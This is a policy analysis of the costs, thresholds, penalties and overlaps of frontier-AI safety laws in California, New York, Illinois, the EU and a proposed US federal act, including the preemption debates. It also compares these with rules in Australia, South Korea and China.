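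Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied several disclosure and governance rules with thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million in the value of a company's public shares. They found significant bunching just below the thresholds and used it to estimate what the rules cost. Holding down the value of its public shares distorts a company's finances, so a company will do it only if complying with the rule would cost more. In the working paper, the rules together cost the median listed company an estimated 4.1 percent of its market value. Even so, regulation explained only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

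The two papers differ partly because nobody can directly observe how much it costs a company to stay below a threshold. If staying below is cheap, many companies may bunch there to avoid even a fairly light rule, whereas if it is expensive, very few may do so even when the rule is heavy.

California's $500 million revenue threshold would probably lead few companies to hold down sales to stay below it. Suppose the heavier duties cost $10 million a year and a company keeps 40 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. A company that expected $520 million in revenue could turn away $20 million in sales, lose $8 million in profit and come out $2 million ahead. Above $525 million, the lost profit would exceed the savings. An AI company that is doubling its revenue every year would pass through the range between $500 million and $525 million almost at once, and holding back sales would only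 postpone its duties by a year.

Exempting small companies also has a drawback. GAO reviewed 100 cases in which a company had to correct its published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73 percent reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses, compared with 59 percent of the others. With samples of 56 and 44 companies, that gap could be chance, but GAO had also found in 2013 that exempt companies corrected their accounts more often. An exemption based on size also doesn't remove every burden. Researchers who testified to the House Financial Services Committee (2025) argued that financial regulation has indirect costs that may not depend on a company's size.

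### How legislators lightened SB 53

California legislators made SB 53 much less burdensome in its final weeks. The Assembly committee lists the changes, which it says were meant to address opponents' concerns. The table shows how five of them reduced the burden and what the bill lost as a result.

| Change | What it saved | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Removed annual independent audits, due from 2030 | Perhaps $1 million a year per developer, but nothing before 2030 | A regular outside check on whether developers follow their frameworks |
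| Raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million | Most of the compliance costs of mid-sized developers | Published frameworks and risk assessments from those companies |
| Cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million | Nothing for companies that comply, and some legal risk for those that make mistakes | Most of the fine's deterrent effect |
| Removed contractors from the whistleblower protections | Some potential lawsuits | Protection for freelance testers and auditors |
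| Made reports on internal use confidential | The risk of revealing unreleased models, but hardly any staff time | Scrutiny by independent researchers |

The threshold was the most valuable of these changes for the companies it affected. Compliance costs of $10 million would take 10 percent of revenue at a developer that earns $100 million. The change may have exempted few frontier developers, since few companies of that size can afford to train a frontier model. However, a company with large investors and no sales falls below either threshold. New York's original bill would have covered such companies because it counted spending on training compute. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory founded by Ilya Sutskever, as a likely example.

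California saved developers less than it seems by removing its audit requirement. The audits would not have started until 2030, so removing them would have saved developers nothing for four years. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the date was meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Illinois has since required audits from 2028, so any large developer that both states cover will have to pay for one anyway.

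The lower maximum penalty is enough to deter a smaller developer but not a very large one. In the earlier example, a developer with $47 billion in revenue gained $9 million by skipping 50 hours of testing. With a one-in-five chance of being penalised, its expected fine is $200,000 under the final law and would have been $2 million under the earlier version, so neither would deter it. A developer with $500 million in revenue would gain only about $96,000 from the same shortcut, which is less than the $200,000 expected fine. A fixed maximum therefore weighs most on the smallest company it covers. SB 1047 would have avoided this by capping penalties at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

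Legislators also limited most reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. This saved a few hours of paperwork per incident, and is the main reason California's officials thought the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law. Most of these changes reduced companies' legal risk and embarrassment more than their costs, and several made it harder to find out whether a developer was keeping its promises.

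### Reports, redactions, start dates and reviews

Other ways of reducing the burden give up much less, and accepting a document that the company already produces gives up the least. Under SB 53, a developer that puts the required information in its system card "shall be deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish a transparency report. This saves the company from rewriting its test results in an official format and readers from comparing two versions. But system cards can run to hundreds of pages, and each developer organises them differently. A short index showing where each required item appears would take a few hours to prepare and save every reader more time than that.

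Redaction reduces the harm from disclosure, but developers must justify each deletion, which adds some clerical work. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* still warns that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets or weaknesses. The trade groups wanted legislators to exempt confidential information altogether, which would spare companies the work of justifying deletions. But readers couldn't tell whether a framework had no limit on biological risk or had one that the company kept secret. California's rule seems the better compromise.

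A later start date gives companies time to hire staff and learn the rules. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. New York's amendments became law in March 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that the January 2027 start date gives developers more time to prepare. Illinois gives them until 2028 for the framework and the audit.

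The delay makes more sense for the audit than for the framework. Auditors need to recruit specialists and agree on methods, whereas every large developer that California covers already has a framework. Waiting also does more harm in this field than in most. If training compute keeps growing four- or fivefold a year, a typical frontier model in January 2028 will use about ten times as much as one did when Illinois passed its law.

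Scheduled reviews can help lawmakers remove duties that turn out to be pointless, but California's yearly review covers only the law's definitions. No one has to check whether the state learns anything from the quarterly summaries, or whether anyone reads the list of languages that a model supports.

A better example comes from financial regulation, where the board that oversees American auditors replaced its standard for checking internal controls in 2007, partly to eliminate procedures it considered unnecessary. GAO reported in 2013 that the cost of these checks had fallen for companies of every size since 2004. Companies and auditors were also gaining experience during those years, so the new standard doesn't account for the whole drop. Still, a similar review of SB 53 could reduce the burden without exempting anyone. The reviewers would need to ask the Office of Emergency Services how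 often it had acted on each kind of report.

### Signing the European Code

The EU reduces uncertainty by offering companies a detailed, optional way to comply. The AI Act's duties are brief and general, and a company that had to interpret them alone could spend a lot on lawyers and still get them wrong. If it signs the Code of Practice, it can show compliance by following the Code. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk.

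Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers weren't on the Commission's first list of signatories.

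A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with the Act. Meta has to show by other means that it assesses and reduces systemic risk, and the Commission has said that companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine. Signing probably saves money for a company that already roughly follows the Code's methods. A company with very different methods might save money by refusing, if its lawyers can persuade the Commission that those methods are just as good.

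However, signing the Code doesn't give a company the legal presumption of compliance that it would get from following an official European technical standard, once one exists. A signatory could follow its own reading of the Code and still be fined if the Commission reads it differently. The Code is also demanding enough that some of what a company saves on legal advice will go to documentation.

### A break-even calculation

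A law can be expensive and still be worth having. One way to judge is to compare its cost with the harm it can be expected to prevent. A regime pays for itself if

C < Δp × L

C is the regime's yearly cost, L is the size of the harm, and Δp is the amount by which the regime lowers the yearly probability of that harm. Suppose ten developers each spend $10 million a year, so that C is $100 million, and the harm would cost $100 billion. The regime breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by 0.1 percentage points, for example from 0.5 percent to 0.4 percent. The reduction needed to break even depends heavily on the size of the harm.

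| Size of the harm | Reduction in yearly probability needed to justify $100 million a year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 percentage points |
| $100 billion | 0.1 percentage points |
| $1 trillion | 0.01 percentage points |

The first row shows the level of property damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under California law. A regime that costs $100 million would be a poor way to prevent harms of that size unless they were very common. The case for it depends on preventing far larger disasters, of a kind that has never happened.

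The formula's biggest weakness is that nobody knows Δp. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain, and there has been little outside assessment of whether developers follow them. The required reduction may also be impossible. If the yearly probability of a $100 billion disaster is only 0.05 percent, no law can lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

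The calculation also leaves out the cost to users of waiting for a useful model. Suppose frontier models bring their users $50 billion in benefits a year and a law delays those benefits by a week. The delay would cost users about $960 million, and the regime would have to lower the probability by about 1.1 percentage points, more than ten times as much as before. Any serious case against a licence or a long mandatory review would start with this cost. The same argument is much weaker against SB 53, which doesn't require developers to delay a release.

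The formula also leaves out factors that favour regulation. It counts deaths only if someone adds their dollar value to L. American transport officials value preventing a death at roughly $13 million, so $100 billion corresponds to about 7,700 deaths, far fewer than in a serious pandemic. The formula ignores people's willingness to pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as they routinely do when they insure their houses. It omits the smaller accidents that the same precautions prevent, and the value of what officials learn that helps them write a better law later.

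Finally, the formula adds up costs and benefits without accounting for who bears or receives them. Developers would pay the $100 million, while most of the people this protects would never know it. A law that drove development to a country without such rules could also impose the cost and lose the benefit.

### New burdens or existing practice

Critics still think these laws slow innovation. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they argue that many state bills, including proposals in California and New York, require costly administrative processes and impose costs outside the state that far outweigh the benefits within it. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center points out that the burden can also accumulate across laws. In its view, the laws in California,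 New York and Illinois are each modest but together are comparable to the EU's AI Act.

Supporters reply that the laws mostly require what responsible companies already do. Anthropic told California legislators that SB 53 would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's bill, said it would not require most AI companies to make many changes. CSIS sees signs of a consensus on frontier AI rules, centered on adopting and publishing safety frameworks, which the major developers were already doing voluntarily.

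If the laws only repeat existing practice, they can't impose heavy costs on the companies that follow it, but they can't make those companies much safer either. Critics who expect a heavy burden and supporters who promise large safety gains therefore both need to name something that developers must now do and didn't do before.

The best answer for supporters comes from Anthropic, which argued in its letter that as models became more powerful, competition could push companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure, and that a law binding all of them would reduce that pressure. On this view, SB 53 costs companies little while they are willing to maintain their current practices, and both its cost and its value rise when one of them wants to stop. This is plausible, but SB 53 is a fairly loose restraint, because a developer can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its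 reasons.

"Existing practice" also means the practice of the largest laboratories. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had safety teams and published frameworks before any law required them, so they could comply by adapting documents they already had. A newer company that passes $500 million in revenue may have to build a safety team and framework from nothing, at significant expense.

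## Overlapping state, federal and foreign rules

A large developer has to comply with several of these laws at once, and some of the work repeats. Following one release and one incident through California, New York, Illinois and the EU shows how much of it does.

### One release

Suppose a developer with $47 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU's Code of Practice and releases a new model worldwide on 1 March 2028, after all the Illinois duties have taken effect.

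| Filing | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish | Publish | Publish | Send an unredacted copy to the AI Office |
| Report on the new model | Publish by release | Publish by release | Publish by release | Send to the AI Office, normally by release |
| Notice of crossing the compute threshold | None | None | None | Within two weeks |
| Disclosure statement and fee | None | Yes | Yes | None |
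| Outside check | None | None | Yearly compliance audit | Evaluation before release, with exceptions |

The developer can publish one framework for all three states, because they require it to cover nearly the same subjects. One system card can also serve as all three transparency reports. The Code calls for more detail, so the developer could write both documents to the European standard, send them to the AI Office in full and publish redacted versions for the states.

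Putting European commitments in the published framework would save work but add legal risk. A promise made to satisfy the AI Office would become enforceable in three states, and a developer that skipped one promised test could owe up to $1 million in each. A cautious developer might therefore do the extra paperwork of keeping its European commitments in a separate document, so that it promises less in the published framework.

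The remaining filings mostly differ from one another, and the American ones are short. The EU AI Act also requires a public summary of the training data, which none of the three frontier laws requires. Direct conflicts are rare, since a company can usually obey every regime by following the strictest rule on each point. The main exception is a possible conflict between Illinois's limits on what auditors may copy and California's requirement that they keep their evidence.

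### One incident

In the earlier example, an intruder tampered with a model that helps a hospital set drug doses, and a patient was injured. The developer would have to notify California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's DIGIT office, two Illinois agencies and the EU's AI Office. If its shares trade in the United States, it would also have to tell investors within four business days of deciding that the incident was material.

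One short notice, sent before the earliest deadline, could probably satisfy all the state agencies. The EU would then want regular updates and a final report on the root cause. The developer could send that fuller report to everyone, but that would give American officials more than they asked for, possibly including evidence that it had broken a promise. Copying a notice to five offices takes minutes, but lawyers need much longer to work out which laws apply and when each deadline starts.

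If the thief copies the weights and nobody is hurt, the European code would require the developer to report the theft within five days. None of the three state laws, which overlap heavily with one another, would require a report.

### Copied definitions and deemed compliance

New York and Illinois made compliance easier by copying California's definitions, so a company that has worked out whether an event is a critical safety incident in one state mostly knows the answer in the others. But they also copied the narrow wording that, in California officials' view, excludes the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI has asked California to broaden its definition. If California alone does so, the three laws will no longer match.

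Under deemed compliance, a company that meets one law is treated as meeting another, so laws can differ without requiring a second filing. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to or stricter than California's. The federal rule must also be intended to detect, assess or reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't have to require companies to report to California.

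A developer that wants to use the designated federal rule must declare this to the office. Following the federal rule then counts as following California's. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53, so California's Attorney General could seek a penalty over a report the developer should have sent to the federal government. Even voluntary federal guidance would become binding on a developer that chose to follow it in place of California's rule.

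This arrangement seems good because it removes duplicate work without removing the duty to report. However, it covers only incident reports and accepts only federal rules, so a developer that has already reported to New York must still file in California. There is also no comprehensive federal reporting rule for California to designate, and the closest thing to one is a bill in the House.

### The FRONTIER Act

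Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill resembles the state laws but is stricter on several points.

| | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous year | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
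| Standards for frameworks | Ten subjects, with no minimum content | Minimum requirements written by the Commerce Department |
| Audit of compliance | None | Every year |
| Theft of weights or loss of control without injury | Not reportable | Reportable within 72 hours |
| False statements | Covers public statements about catastrophic risk | Covers transparency reports and some filings with the government, but not other public statements |
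| Whistleblowers | Protected | No provisions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day for most duties, $10 million for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model |

The spending test would cover a start-up that had earned $60 million and spent $1.5 billion over three years, which California puts in its lighter tier. A laboratory with rich investors but no sales would still avoid the heavier duties. Commerce officials could raise the bill's thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so they couldn't extend the rules this way to a small, efficient model that turned out to be dangerous.

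The reporting rule would close the gap that the Hugging Face hack exposed, because developers would have to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so under a broad reading OpenAI could have had to file a report for each of the more than 80 episodes that California alleges. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies of incident reports, so developers wouldn't have to file separate ones.

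Daily penalties can also make skipping tests unprofitable. If the developer that skipped 50 hours of pathogen testing kept its model on sale for another 100 days, and a court treated each day as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $100 million. With a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected penalty would be up to $20 million, well above the $9 million gain in the earlier example.

The annual audit follows the Illinois version closely but gives auditors access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer couldn't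 tone down the findings first.

The verifier would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is surprisingly permissive. A model with $50 billion in yearly benefits could pass despite a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, because the expected yearly loss would be only $10 billion. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, which would give verifiers some reason to be strict.

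The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals allowed on fresh findings. Unlike Anthropic's draft bill, the act wouldn't require a judge to approve an order first. These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use an export-control order, as they did against Anthropic in June, if they gave a different reason.

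### What section 9(b) would displace

Under section 9(b), no state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. A court might read "new" as covering only duties that states adopt after the federal law, which would leave SB 53 in force. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets.

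States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's suit against OpenAI would probably survive, since it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law. SB 53's broad ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might not survive. Its whistleblower protections seem safer, because retaliation isn't among the three areas.

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would override state law more widely than the Act's federal duties would replace it. A threshold of 10^26 operations limits the duties, but section 9(b) would protect anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. If a company made a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, a state couldn't require it to disclose the catastrophic risks, and the Act wouldn't either.

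The bill gives developers a year after enactment to publish a federal framework but does not delay preemption under section 9(b). As drafted, states could lose the power to enforce their framework requirements months before the federal requirement began. Congress could fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties apply.

Obernolte and Trahan had released a different proposal, the Great American AI Act, as a discussion draft on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a 269-page draft that also covers jobs, cybersecurity and research. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Section 9(b) names narrower subjects but has no expiry date. At a debate on 1 December, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year limit. Keith attributes that limit to the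 FRONTIER Act, but it comes from the June draft.

### Trahan's federal floor

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would turn section 9(b) into floor preemption, which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does and override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast reports that she has not released the full text.

California's 15-day reporting deadline would presumably yield to the federal 72-hour deadline, and California's broader ban on false statements would survive. The Illinois law is harder to compare. It would require an audit of a company that earned $600 million last year and spent $800 million on AI over three years, but the FRONTIER Act would not. For the largest developers, however, the federal checks are stricter than the Illinois audit. Whether the Illinois law is "more protective" depends on whether a court compares whole statutes, individual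 provisions or their effect on one company.

Federal medical privacy rules already work this way, leaving "more stringent" state laws in force. Hospitals that operate in several states therefore still have to check federal and state rules against each other. A federal floor would give frontier developers a single set of rules only if it were strong enough that states saw no need to add to it. It would reduce duplicate paperwork more reliably if it also required states to accept a federal report that contained everything they wanted.

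### The argument for one national standard

Supporters of a single standard argue that a company shouldn't need 50 legal opinions to release one product. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December debate that differing state definitions create uncertainty and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. One of his main examples was age checks on websites, where some laws require companies to verify ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. His point about definitions applies to frontier law, because states could count training compute differently. His point about small businesses is less relevant, since few of them train models with 10^26 operations.

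CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI adoption speeds up. Federal taxes take roughly 17 percent of national output, so that revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in additional output.

The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA supplied its own assumptions about both. If state laws slowed adoption half as much as CCIA assumes, the total might fall to about $320 billion. The analysis also covers AI legislation in general, with 1,134 state bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. The three frontier laws bind a few companies and don't require them to delay releases,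 so these laws could account for only a small part of any loss.

Fiefia, a Republican, described the states as "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches before Congress chooses one. The FRONTIER Act is good evidence for this, because it adapts California's framework and Illinois's audit. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked.

But frontier AI is poorly suited to such an experiment. If Illinois audits a developer, the improvements reach users in Texas too, so comparing the two states won't show whether audits work. One state's rules can also set practice for the whole country, including for people who never voted for its legislators. Fiefia accepts part of this argument and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, while keeping children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states.

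Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then use ordinary conflict preemption, which displaces a state law when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose. This would give companies a common standard, and Congress wouldn't have to guess which state rules will prove useful.

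### Preemption without a statute

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried, without Congress, to discourage such laws. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

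An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law, but the override must rest on a federal statute, a lawful regulation or the Constitution itself. Butler has made this argument against the order, and EPIC repeated it when the Federal Trade Commission claimed in a proposed policy statement that federal law implicitly displaces some state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

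The Justice Department could argue that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* quotes the White House describing AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon". This argument has been harder to make since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state rule can therefore impose most of its costs elsewhere and still be constitutional, at least if it treats local and outside companies alike.

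The order has had some effect anyway. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat of losing broadband money influenced Virginia legislators to hold back on AI legislation, even though the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the state laws it considers onerous. Colorado replaced its broader AI Act with a milder law before a court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and xAI.

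The clearest case involving frontier AI was in Utah. Fiefia's HB 286 used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those running popular chatbots that children might use would also have had to publish a child protection plan. Whistleblowers could have sued. On 12 February, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

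Concern about a patchwork can't fully explain this opposition, because HB 286 would have given developers much the same frontier duties they already had in California. The White House may have objected to the additional duties, or to any state regulating AI development. The letter doesn't seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. In a June primary he beat a sitting state senator 69.5 to 30.5 percent, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

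### Prospects in the new Congress

H.R. 9925 lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors but no action after the bill went to committee in July.

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

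The change to floor preemption, which lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones, makes a deal harder to reach. Jay Obernolte's office promoted the original bill as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan's outline removes much of that benefit, which was a major reason for Republicans and companies to accept the audits. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* predicts that Democrats will treat federal rules as a floor, so they could now be reluctant to vote for the original bill.

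Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act. At the December debate, Butler didn't expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident of one. Schruers expected some federal action but was unsure how comprehensive it would be. So developers should probably plan to follow the state laws in 2027.

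### Australia, South Korea and China

Other countries are adopting similar duties, which could let companies reuse more of their compliance work. Australia still has to define the incidents that companies would report under the six duties its government proposed on 10 November. California's definition would be convenient for developers, but it would probably exclude the Medicare intrusion that led to the proposals. The definitions in the FRONTIER Act would suit Australia better, because they cover a loss of control even if nobody is injured.

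South Korea's AI Basic Act sets the same 10^26 threshold as the American state laws. A developer above it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A company could base much of this submission on the framework and risk assessments it prepares under those state laws. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

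China defines coverage differently. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, regardless of how much compute is behind them. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The framework a developer writes for California would be of limited use in that assessment, which is largely about prohibited content.

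The Measures also exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A modest public chatbot can therefore need official clearance while a far more powerful unreleased model does not. California would let the developer release either model without approval, but would require a large developer to manage catastrophic risks from the powerful one even if it were never released. A Chinese company that trained a frontier model and offered it in California could fall under both systems, although California's Attorney General would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American staff or assets.
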